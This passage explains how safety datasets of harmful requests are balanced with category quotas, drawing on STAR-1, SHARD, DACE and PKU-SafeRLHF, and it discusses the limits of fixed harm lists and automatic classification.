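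Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, balanced a safety dataset for models that reason before answering. They collected 529,816 harmful requests from 18 sources, and deduplication left 40,961. They had a model write a response to each, then kept the 2,368 to which GPT-4o gave full marks on three criteria. To get down to 1,000, they repeatedly removed the example with the highest value of

share of its source × share of its harm category

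unless either share was below average, in which case the value was 0. If an example's source supplies 20% of the set and its category 30%, the value is 0.06. An example from a scarce category has a value of 0, so it stays while more common ones go. Training on the result improved safety by an average of 40% on four benchmarks and reduced reasoning scores by 1.1%. The balancing came last, however, so it couldn't bring back a rare case that had failed to get full marks.

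Quotas have practical advantages over distances. Anyone can read the list of categories, and a category keeps its reserved places even if an embedding puts it near something harmless. The main weakness of quotas is that they cover only harms somebody has already listed. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o assign each request to one or more of eight categories, so a harm outside that list had no reserved places. *SHARD* (2026) uses five categories, and adding a new kind of harm requires only a name, but somebody must first think of that harm.

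A category can also be removed for reasons unrelated to its importance. *DACE* (2026), which trains attacking and defending models together, started from a standard list of 14 harms and removed two. It removed sexual content because the automatic checker made too many mistakes on harmless prompts, and misuse of tools for running code because the text-only model had no such tools. Both decisions make sense for the experiment, but a developer who reused the shorter list for a model with these tools would have no category covering their misuse.

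Sorting requests into categories is difficult too. PKU-SafeRLHF used 19 categories and found that finer ones overlap more and that annotators applied them inconsistently. Equal quotas for 1,000 examples would give 200 to each of five categories, but only about 53 to each of 19. Automatic sorting may be least reliable for rare categories, where it matters most. SHARD's classifier was right 89.6% of the time overall but did worst on the privacy and property category, probably because it had fewer training examples for it.

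A correct category can still miss important examples. A quota for self-harm could fill up with explicit requests and leave out people who only hint that they are at risk, so hints may need a separate quota. For harms that nobody has listed, a developer can keep an "other" category and have people read what falls into it. At the 4% rate in the earlier log, reviewers could expect about four of the next 100 incidents to be of kinds not yet in the log, and could then reserve places for each new kind.
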